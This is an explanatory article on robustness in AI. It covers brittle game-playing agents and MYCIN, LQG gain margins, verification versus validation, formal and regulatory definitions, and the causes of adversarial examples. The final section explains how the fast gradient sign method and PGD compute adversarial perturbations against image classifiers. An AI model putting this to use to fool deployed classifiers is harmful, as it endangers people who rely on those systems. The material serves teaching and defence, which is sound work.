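# What "robust AI" means and how verification and validation establish it

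## The basic terms and where they come from

Robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps a stated property or level of performance under a stated range of changes. These changes, called perturbations, may affect the input, the surroundings or the system itself, and may come from chance, nature or an adversary. Brittleness, the opposite, is a sharp loss of correct behaviour after a small or unforeseen change, often without warning from the system. Engineers use verification and validation to learn how robust a system is. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do and under which conditions. Validation shows with evidence that the system meets the needs of its intended use.

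The Atari game Freeway provides an example of both brittle and robust behaviour. The player steers a chicken across a highway, and a car that hits the chicken knocks it back and holds it still for a few seconds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested programs that had learned the game by trial and error over 200 million frames of play. They stopped all the cars, which made crossing the road trivial. The score of a program called C51 fell from 32 to 0, while that of another, IMPALA, rose from 33 to 35. People with ten to fifteen minutes of practice doubled their score, from 17.7 to 35.8.

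IMPALA is not robust to every change. In another variant of the game, labelled "stop all cars edge", C51 scored 34 while IMPALA fell to 11. A program can cope with one change and fail badly under another that looks similar.

Pong shows the cause more clearly. The computer opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so the paddle's position indicates the ball's height, and many programs learn to rely on it. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the learning program. A program called DQN, which had been winning by 19 points, then lost by 15, while random play loses by about 21. The human players did badly in both versions, but their score improved slightly, from −15.2 to −12.2. A cue that happens to go with the right answer during training but later stops doing so is called a shortcut.

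When 15 games were each changed in one way, people did better after the change in 13 of them, while even IMPALA, the steadiest of the standard programs, lost more than half its performance in 10. Blüml and colleagues chose these cases because they expected people to cope and because most programs did badly on them. The experiment therefore shows that such failures exist and are easy to find, but it is much weaker evidence of how common they are.

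### Brittle programs

McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, made the same complaint about expert systems decades before there were learned game players. These programs were meant to embody a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field, and they often performed impressively within it. McCarthy nevertheless called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations. He attributed this to a lack of common sense.

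His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It prompted the physician for the patient's name, age and sex, then for the suspected organisms, the site of infection, the symptoms and the laboratory results, and then recommended a course of antibiotics. The physician could type only single words or stock phrases. MYCIN used a collection of rules, each with a pattern and an action. If the pattern matched what the database held about the case, the program carried out the action. MYCIN could also explain its reasoning, so that the physician could decide whether to accept the advice.

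The program performed well when used as intended. McCarthy reports that it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial disease when the experts had to work in the same way. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites, antibiotics and treatments, but left out nearly everything around the infection, including doctors, hospitals, illness and death. It could not reason about the patient either, and it never compared one patient's infection with another's.

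McCarthy then supposed that a physician tells MYCIN the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends only two weeks of tetracycline. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course was over, because the diarrhoea needs urgent treatment. When a physician entered a bacterium that MYCIN had no entry for, such as the one behind Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished, it replied "unrecognized response". That reply is irritating, but at least the physician knows to look elsewhere. The cholera advice is more dangerous because nothing in the output indicates a problem.

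People disagreed even then about how much this mattered in practice. Nobody had put MYCIN into routine use, and McCarthy asked experts in the area whether it would be right to sell it to doctors. Some thought so, provided that someone kept its database up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it could not recognize when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that programmers underrate their users, and he expected a physician to know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea. He concluded that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense as long as its user has some. On that view, the program and the physician together may be robust even though the program alone is brittle, but this defence gets weaker as the human does less of the checking.

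Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, contrasted programs with people more broadly. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him from an interview as saying that "almost any error will completely paralyze a typical computer program". Minsky added that a person whose first attempt fails finds another way to proceed, since people usually know several ways of doing a thing. He was speaking about programs in general and offered no measurements. The failure he described also differs from the cholera case, where the program was not paralysed. But his observation suggests a remedy, which is to have more than one method available.

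Dietterich argues that designers cannot simply add the missing rules, because no list will ever be complete. A list of what a car needs in order to start might include fuel, battery power and working parts but omit the condition that there be no potato in the tailpipe. Nor can anyone list all the consequences of an action. Dietterich separates known unknowns, the uncertain quantities that a system's model includes, from unknown unknowns, which the model leaves out. He also warns that optimisation, the standard way of building AI systems, proceeds as if the objective and the model were correct. The best solution often lies at the very edge of what the model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Control engineers had encountered this problem forty years earlier.

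### Robustness in control theory

Control theory is the mathematics of devices, such as autopilots, that measure what a machine is doing and correct it. Its leading method in the early 1970s was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The designer describes the machine (the "plant") with linear equations, treats disturbances and sensor errors as random noise, and sets penalties for straying from the target and for using the controls. The theory then gives the controller with the lowest average penalty. In this controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state of the plant from noisy measurements, and a feedback rule multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers to produce the control signal.

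Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe engineers' attempts to use this on realistic problems. In a classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine caused the vessel to surface unexpectedly in a simulation of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that "common sense pragmatic techniques" were needed to modify the design that pure theory had produced. According to Safonov and Fan, theorists had assumed that the model of the plant was accurate enough and had stopped asking what would happen if it was not. The vocabulary of robustness came out of these problems. Edward Davison introduced the term "robust" to control theory in 1976, and in the same year Michael Safonov and Michael Athans used "robustness" to mean the distance between a control system and instability.

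One measure of that distance is the gain margin. Suppose a controller is designed for a rudder that turns ten degrees on a given command, but the real rudder turns eleven. The gain is then 10 per cent higher than assumed. The gain margin is the amount by which the gain can differ from its assumed value before the controller's corrections amplify errors instead of reducing them, making the system unstable. A system with a wide margin can tolerate an inaccurate model, but an error too small to measure may destabilize a system whose margin is near zero.

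Safonov and Fan recount that theorists first proved a guarantee for controllers that can measure the whole state of the plant exactly and need no filter. In that case, the optimal design always remains stable if the gain is halved or increased by any amount. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, whose entire abstract is "There are none", gave a counterexample showing that no similar guarantee exists in the realistic case, where measurements are noisy and partial.

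The example is small enough to follow. *no gain margins lqg* (2017), a set of online notes, works through it step by step. The plant has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, which change over time according to

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w  
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

Here u is the control signal and w is a random disturbance. The controller sees only x₁, blurred by sensor noise. Two numbers describe the optimal controller. The feedback strength is f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q is the weight the designer puts on keeping the sum of x₁ and x₂ near zero. The filter strength is d = 2 + √(4 + σ²), where σ² is the size of the disturbance. Now let the real plant respond to m times the control signal, when the designer assumed m = 1. The system can be stable only if both of these hold:

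1 + (1 − m)df > 0  
d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

The first condition means that m must stay below 1 + 1/(df), so the room for error shrinks as d and f grow. If d = f = 10,000 and the gain is too high by one part in a million, the left side of the first condition is 1 − 100 = −99 and the system is unstable. It is still stable if the gain is too low by the same amount. The instability arises because the filter predicts the plant's motion partly from the control signal, using the gain the designer assumed, and the large values of d and f magnify the resulting error.

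No setting of the weights gives this design a comfortable margin. In this example d and f can never be smaller than 4, and when both are 4 the formula allows the gain to rise by only 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. When both are 10 it allows 1 per cent. The one-in-a-million figure depends on weights an engineer would be unlikely to choose, since f = 10,000 requires a weight q of about a hundred million. But if the controller can measure both x₁ and x₂ exactly, the calculation in *no gain margins lqg* shows that, with the same f = 10,000, the system is stable for every gain from 0.0004 times the assumed value upwards.

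The proof that an LQG controller is optimal is correct, but it covers only the model and doesn't establish what happens when the plant differs slightly from it. Anyone who uses the method therefore has to check the margin of each design separately. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, later dismissed even the guarantees for exact measurement as having no practical value, and remarked that robustness "has always been the point of feedback". In the theory that grew out of the dispute, engineers describe a set of possible plants around the model and check whether one controller keeps all of them stable. This requires stating the range of changes in advance, which AI researchers have since had to learn to do. Definitions of robustness still differ over how exactly to state that range.

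### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A person could read MYCIN's rules and Doyle's equations, but most current AI systems rest on neural networks, which can't be read that way. A neural network is made of connected units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where z is the sum, so positive sums stay the same and negative ones become zero. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the unit outputs 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0. ReLU lets a large network represent very intricate functions, made up of flat pieces that meet at creases. If the units had no non-linear function, any number of layers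 could be replaced by a single weighted sum plus a constant.

A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples (or, for a game, uses the score), and repeatedly shifts each weight a little in the direction that improves the result. The programmer writes this procedure and chooses the examples, but the behaviour comes from the training and is spread over thousands or billions of weights. A physician who distrusted MYCIN could look up the rule that led it to recommend tetracycline and see what the rule left out, whereas C51 has no rule about cars to look up.

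Software that highlights the parts of an image a network responds to can help, but it may also mislead. Blüml and colleagues point out that in Pong, such tools highlight the ball and both paddles. This looks like a sensible way to play, so it hides the program's reliance on the opponent's paddle. Researchers found the shortcut only when they changed the game. Adversarial examples, which are images with small deliberate changes, expose similar weaknesses in networks that recognise objects.

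*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) explains the use of learning by the designers' incomplete knowledge of the environment. Ordinary software runs on a machine whose workings are fixed and known, and its correctness is relative to that machine. A robot or a self-driving car operates in surroundings that its designers understand only in part, so they let the system learn what they could not write down. This incomplete knowledge also makes the resulting system harder to verify.

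### Verification and validation

The definitions in general use come from the standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. It defines validation the same way, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". A requirement is a statement that expresses a need, along with its constraints and conditions.

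The definitions of verification and validation differ only slightly on paper. Russell and colleagues make the difference easier to remember by pairing verification with the question "Did I build the system right?" and validation with "Did I build the right system?" MYCIN's advice on cholera shows how a system can pass verification and fail validation. If the requirement is to recommend a drug that kills the organism the physician has named, the advice meets it, and an engineer could verify this by going through the rules. A validation exercise that followed actual cholera patients would find that they died. The LQG controllers had a similar problem, since their mathematics was right but the simulated submarine still came to the surface.

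These two sources use the terms slightly differently. Under the ISO/IEC definition, any objective evidence can support verification, including a test. Russell and colleagues use "verification" more narrowly, for a proof that the system has certain formal properties, and this is the usual sense in research on neural networks. They also write "validity" instead of "validation", and use it to mean that a system that meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences. A proof alone cannot rule those out, if only because it depends on assumptions about the system's environment.

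In machine learning, "validation" has another meaning, which regularly causes confusion. Developers commonly divide their examples into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to estimate the errors of candidate models and choose between them, and use the test data to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new examples. In a separate entry, ISO/IEC define validation data as samples for assessing the prediction error of a candidate model. The document does not fully separate the two senses, because a note to that entry refers to the general definition of validation while discussing the choice of a model.

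The difference matters greatly to someone deciding whether to use a system. If a hospital's developers train ten networks to read X-rays and pick the one with the fewest errors on a validation set drawn from the same archive as the training images, they learn which of the ten does best on that archive. They have not yet begun validation in the older sense, which would test whether the network helps radiologists at another hospital with a different scanner and sicker patients.

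## What a claim of robustness has to state

If the hospital's developers said only that their X-ray network was robust, nobody could check the claim. They might mean that its accuracy holds up with a different scanner, that a little noise in an image never changes its diagnosis, or that it works as well for sicker patients as for healthier ones. A testable claim has to state four things: which system it concerns, which property stays the same, which changes the system faces, and how strictly the property must hold (in every case, on average, or in all but a small fraction of cases).

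Two philosophers have worked out a similar analysis for machine learning. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. A domain sets how far the modifier may change, and a tolerance sets how far the target may move in response. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

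d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D

Here D is the domain, α is the tolerance, and d measures the distance between two values of the target. The expression do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m, as in an experiment. For the X-ray network, T might be accuracy, M the scanner, D a list of five scanner models and α two percentage points. If the network's accuracy is 94 per cent on the hospital's own scanner and 91 per cent on one of the five, the claim is false, however well the network does on the other four.

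What the claim should specify depends on how the system will be used. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much smaller tolerance for a tool that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Developers of a self-driving car have to consider attackers, whereas an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus has more reason to worry that people will change their behaviour in response to the forecast. The target can be accuracy, a single prediction, or the explanation that a system gives for a prediction.

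In this scheme, the choice of target only implies whether a claim is about an average or a single case, since accuracy is an average and a prediction is not. It is safer to state this separately, because one kind of claim can easily be true of a system while the other is false.

### Three claims about one classifier

A made-up classifier, simple enough to check by hand, shows how. It takes a greyscale photograph of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies half of the brightness values by +1 and the other half by −1, adds the results and a constant, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Real networks are far more complicated, but within each of the flat pieces that make up a ReLU network, the output is also a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose one photograph of a stop sign gets a total of 50, and none of its pixels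 is close to pure black or pure white.

| Claim | Property | Changes | How strictly | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen noise | Answer for this photograph | Each pixel moves by up to 0.01 | Every case | No |
| Random noise | Answer for this photograph | Each pixel moves up or down by 0.01, on a coin toss | All but one case in a million | Yes |
| Dusk | Share of right answers over many such photographs | Every pixel darkens by 0.1 | On average, losing at most one percentage point | Yes |

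The claim about chosen noise fails because an attacker can make the change to every pixel lower the total. If the attacker darkens each pixel that has weight +1 by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has weight −1 by the same amount, the 10,000 changes lower the total by 100, from 50 to −50, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. When coin tosses decide whether each pixel is darkened or brightened, the changes mostly cancel out. Their combined effect is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, and the chance that they lower the total by 50 is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Dusk changes each pixel ten times as much as the noise does, but the total stays the same because darkening the pixels with positive weights lowers it by 500 and darkening those with negative weights raises it by 500.

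A salesman who called this classifier robust to noise and poor light and a security researcher who called it brittle would both be right. A classifier can also withstand chosen noise but fail in poor light. If every pixel has the weight +1 and the constant is set so that photographs of stop signs score about 150, noise of up to 0.01 per pixel can't lower a total by more than 100, so the claim about chosen noise is true. But dusk lowers every total by 1,000, so the classifier misses every stop sign.

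*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that adversarial examples, which it defines as the nearest inputs that get a different answer, are insufficient for assessing robustness in the real world. In the original classifier, the nearest such image is only about 0.005 per pixel away. An attacker can use that figure, but it does not reveal that random noise and dusk are harmless.

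### Local robustness and distance

The claim about chosen noise has the form that researchers call local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

Here x is one input, such as the photograph of the stop sign, and x′ is any input no further than ε from it. The bars denote distance, and p sets how it is measured. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, list 0, 2 and ∞ as the common values of p. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, explain them in terms of an input's coordinates, which for an image are its pixels. L₀ is the number of pixels that differ. L₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

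A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another. A sticker that covers 100 pixels and alters each by 0.5 has an L₀ distance of 100, an L₂ distance of 5 and an L∞ distance of 0.5. Noise of 0.01 on all 10,000 pixels has distances of 10,000, 1 and 0.01. A proof for every change up to 0.01 in L∞ therefore covers the noise but not the sticker, and the reverse is true of a proof for every change of up to 100 pixels in L₀. A value of ε is hard to interpret unless the claim also states the measure and the scale of the pixel values.

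Some changes do not fit any of these measures. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of an image classifier that must still recognise a car after a 5-degree rotation of the picture. Even a slight rotation moves edges across many pixels and changes some of those pixels a great deal. A distance large enough to include the rotated car would also include pictures that no longer show a car, so the claim has to describe the rotation itself.

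Neighbourhoods have to be defined differently for text. Another example from AESIA is a system that sorts reports into true and false, where the worst error is to dismiss a true one. The tester takes equal numbers of both kinds, randomly replaces 5 per cent of the words with others from a general Spanish vocabulary, and checks whether the label changes. But replacing a word can change what a report means, so a different label might be correct. The formula for local robustness has the same weakness, because it is a sensible requirement only if every input within the distance should get the same answer as the original.

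The formula also doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a program that labels every image "stop sign" is locally robust at every input, for any distance.

### Every case, most cases or the average

Zhang and colleagues give a broader definition that does include correctness. They write E(S) for the correctness of a system S, meaning the probability that its answer on future data matches the true one, and δ(S) for the same system after a perturbation. Robustness is then a measure of the difference

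r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

so that a smaller r means a more robust system. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right in clear weather and 900 right in fog, the estimate of r is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The perturbation need not affect the input. Zhang and colleagues also include changes to the training data, the learning program and the software framework, none of which the formula for local robustness covers.

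However, an average can hide what happens to individual images. If fog turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, r is zero even though 100 answers have changed. A program that guesses at random among ten labels also has an r of about zero, since it is right about a tenth of the time with or without fog. So r is informative only alongside the original accuracy. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that the whole practice of judging robustness under changed data by measures such as accuracy lacks a theoretical justification.

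Hornischer (2026) proved in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that local robustness at every possible input is too strict a requirement. Suppose we can gradually turn a picture of a stop sign into a picture of a speed limit sign, with every picture along the way still realistic. Take a series of these pictures from first to last, each less than ε from the next. If the classifier is locally robust at every one of them, it must give each picture the same answer as the one before, so it gives both signs the same answer. When such a path connects every pair of realistic inputs, the only classifier that meets the requirement is one that gives them all the same answer.

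The result does not apply when a gap wider than ε separates the classes, because then no such series exists. Some tasks may have such a gap, but Hornischer points out that in others, many inputs have neighbours of both classes within ε.

The demand becomes too weak if each input can have its own safe distance ε, with no minimum. A typical network's output changes continuously with its input, so if its confidence in "stop sign" is above a cut-off of 0.9 for one image, it stays above 0.9 within some tiny distance of that image. Almost any such network would then count as robust in recognising stop signs, including one that a small sticker can fool.

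Hornischer considers a probabilistic version more promising, though not settled. A tester changes an input at random, with small changes more likely than large ones, and requires that more than a stated fraction of the changed inputs, say 0.7, get the same answer. This suits a system whose disturbances are random, but it does not protect against an attacker. In the stop sign example, the answer almost certainly survives random noise, but someone who knows the weights can still change it every time.

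### Definitions that cover every system

Standards bodies and lawmakers need a definition that fits more than image classifiers. The oldest such definition in common use, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, is from a glossary of software terms by the engineers' association IEEE. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". This suits a program that might receive letters where it needs a number. By that standard, MYCIN did reasonably well when it rejected a bacterium it had no entry for. Its advice on cholera is harder to fault because the input was valid, as adversarial photographs usually are.

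The 2021 ISO/IEC document that defines verification and validation defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No real system could do that. An image recognition system, for example, fails when its camera is covered. A note explains that the document deals mainly with changes to the input, and that the definition is broad so as not to exclude other circumstances, such as hardware failure. The first step in the ISO/IEC procedure is to state the robustness goals by choosing what to test and how to measure it, so nobody is expected to test the definition as it stands.

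NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the US standards institute is now revising, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". Two easy circumstances might be enough to meet this definition. NIST adds that robustness extends to uses nobody anticipated, and that a system in an unexpected setting should minimise potential harm to people. Minimising harm is different from maintaining performance. A delivery robot that stops when its camera fails is no longer performing at all, but it may have prevented an injury.

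*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act turns some ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article sets no threshold. It requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it, but doesn't require them to do the same for robustness. It also places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so a lawyer and a machine-learning researcher may well use "robustness" to mean different things. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the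 Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I.

The article's use of "resilient" adds to the confusion, because NIST distinguishes robustness from both resilience and reliability. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Resilience is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. A car's sign reader is reliable if it works for 10,000 hours in the daylight it was built for, and robust if it still reads most signs in fog. If low sun blinds the camera and the reader recovers within a second, it is resilient. A system can have any one of these qualities without the others. Usage varies even among standards bodies. According to an ISO/IEC draft on assessing neural networks, ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as part of reliability.

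In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so nobody can assess it from an abstract definition. They begin with the common idea that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output, and ask what counts as small and which output matters. The answers depend on the use. A video filter for children should block harmful material even if it also blocks some harmless videos, and a shop might accept false alarms from a detector that catches most shoplifters. A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of error has increased.

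They also compare two similar studies that used convolutional networks, a kind of neural network suited to images, to detect disease. One network looked for kidney cancer in slides of stained tissue, and researchers tested it against six methods of attack at three strengths each. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, with no attacker involved. Both groups compared the same score, which measures how well a network separates the sick from the healthy, before and after the change. Neither result would have been much help in judging the other kind of robustness.

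There are still good reasons to define robustness broadly. A law that covers both medical scanners and the grading of school work cannot list every change that matters to each, and any list would leave out failures nobody had thought of. Shared terms also let people in different industries compare their work. Tamponi and colleagues accept this and would keep general standards for principles and terminology, but add specific ones for each field, with a catalogue of the relevant perturbations. They object that the standards now in preparation are nearly all general. AESIA expects one of these, the draft prEN 18229-2, to become the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness under the Act.

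The disagreement is therefore more about who decides what the definition leaves open than about the definition itself. If providers decide this alone, they can choose changes that their systems already withstand.

### Changes that nobody has listed

Dietterich gives a wider list of what a high-stakes system has to withstand: mistakes by its human operators, badly specified goals, cyberattack, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model leaves out. It is odd to call a badly specified goal a change. Dietterich's example is a self-driving car whose passenger asks to get to the airport as soon as possible. A car that takes this literally might break the law or injure pedestrians. To count that as a failure, the robustness claim must name what the passenger wanted, not just obedience to the command, as the property to preserve.

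Of the five, Dietterich is most concerned with the unknown unknowns, the things the model leaves out. Known unknowns are easier to state in a claim. If engineers know that the density of fog varies, they can list its range among the changes, but they cannot list something that has not occurred to them. Dietterich also thinks a complete model would not be desirable even if it were possible. In machine learning, the error rate grows roughly with the complexity of the model divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous number of examples.

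Specifying the changes in the four-part claim makes it testable, but excludes the surprises that people often have in mind when they ask for a robust system. Testers can test for surprises indirectly by trying changes that the designers did not plan for, as Blüml and colleagues did when they stopped the cars in Freeway. Such a test provides some evidence about how the system handles surprises in general, although a designer who has seen the result can train the system for that particular change.

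In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) asked what a system would need internally to cope with unforeseen situations. He defines "robust artificial intelligence" as intelligence that applies what it knows systematically and reliably to a wide range of problems, and carries it from one context to another as an ordinary adult would. He contrasts it with "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. IMPALA's results in the two versions of Freeway fit that description.

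Marcus trained a simple neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones such as 0010, 1000 and 1010. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but when given 1111 it typically answered 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. People who see the same examples conclude that the rule is to copy the input, but the examples fit "copy the first three digits and write 0" equally well. To get the odd numbers right, a learner needs a further assumption, such as that all the digits work in the same way.

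Marcus concluded that robust systems need knowledge, reasoning and explicit internal models of the world, and that without them AI would "forever resemble GPT-2", a 2019 language model. When GPT-2 was given a passage in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it put the number now on the log at seventeen. His prediction has not held up. Language models are now far more capable than GPT-2, largely because developers scaled up the kind of training that Marcus thought would not suffice. The experiment with binary numbers is still valid, since it concerns what examples can determine. But Marcus's proposal is a theory about what produces robustness, and someone who wants to know whether a given system is robust still has to choose the changes and test it.

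### Robust, verified and validated

Russell and colleagues use "robust" in its widest sense, to mean that AI's benefits are guaranteed and systems "do what we want them to do". They divide the research this requires into four areas: verification, validity, security (preventing deliberate manipulation) and control (people's ability to correct a system after it has started to operate). In this sense, a classifier that gives the same wrong answer in all weathers is not robust, although it satisfies the formula for local robustness. The wide sense expresses what people ultimately care about, but it leaves every part of the claim unspecified, including who "we" are.

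"Robust" does not mean the same thing as "verified and validated". For the stop-sign classifier with all its weights at +1, one line of arithmetic verifies that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can alter its answer for a sign that scores 150. The same classifier fails completely at dusk. The proof is still correct, because it does not cover the larger pixel changes that dusk causes.

Validation would catch the fault only if the intended use included poor light. Suppose a warehouse uses the same classifier to find stop signs among other stock under constant lighting. The classifier could pass every trial there, and the engineers would be right to call it validated for that purpose. If the company later mounts it on a delivery van, the earlier result is still true, but it doesn't cover conditions on the road.

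A system may also be robust without anyone having tested it. Freiesleben and Grote note that the changes in a claim do not have to take place, as long as the target would remain stable if they did. If the X-ray network would keep its accuracy on all five scanners, it is robust to the change of scanner even before anyone has tried the other four. But the hospital would have no evidence of this yet, and so no good reason to rely on it.

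## How brittleness is found, measured and reduced by training

A claim of local robustness covers every input within a stated distance of a given input, so a single one in that range that gets a different answer disproves the claim. Such inputs are easy to find for ordinary image classifiers. When researchers first reported them in deep networks, nobody knew why a change too faint to see could turn one confident answer into another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that tiny changes to many pixels can add up, even though each has little effect alone.

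### Why small changes add up

The stop-sign classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, was vulnerable for this reason. If an attacker moves each input of such a classifier by ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The score then moves by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only 0.015, if the weights are all about equally large.

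A shift of 5.9 reverses the answer for a photograph that scores −4 but not for one that scores −20, so the effect of a shift depends on the original score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. When they changed every pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99 per cent, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

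Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear that an attack which treats them as linear should work. Designers choose units such as ReLU because nearly linear behaviour makes a network easier to train. The attack usually succeeded. One deep network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

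The arithmetic only partly explains adversarial examples. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, calls the large number of inputs a "potential cause" of them. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, could in principle give a constant answer around each training image. Ordinary training does not require this. The arithmetic also does not explain why training produces weights that leave the network so exposed.

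### Features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to faint patterns in images that do predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. Training rewards only correct answers, so a network will use these patterns as readily as it uses an animal's ears or tail.

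Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a new class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it that way, and relabelled it to match. A person might see an obvious dog labelled "ship". They then trained a fresh network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent for normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

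The new labels might still have been weakly correlated with the visible content. A second version therefore gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so that anything the network learned from visible content would mislead it in the test. The new network still got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned patterns from the small alterations that also held for real photographs. This also helps to explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another trained separately, since both have probably learned the same patterns.

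Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes too, and other researchers have built some that use no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

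The two accounts are compatible. The sum over many inputs explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, and fragile features explain why training produces weights that respond to them.

### How a gradient attack works

An attacker who knows the weights can find a damaging change to an image with almost the same calculation that trained the network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. It does this using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight affects the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for each pixel instead, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

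The one-step version, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so if the values for three pixels are 0.3, −0.02 and 0.001, the attacker raises the first and third pixels by ε and lowers the second by ε. This is the best attack on a linear classifier that chooses between two classes. In a deep network, the gradient may change direction after a short move, so a single long step can fail.

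Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recalculates the direction each time. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change it by up to 8, its brightness must stay between 92 and 108.

1. The attacker starts from a random point in the allowed range of 92 to 108, say 105.
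2. The gradient is positive, so the attacker adds a step of 2 and gets 107.
3. The new gradient is also positive. Another step would give 109, which is outside the range, so the attacker sets the pixel to 108. This is the projection.
4. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step takes the pixel back to 106.

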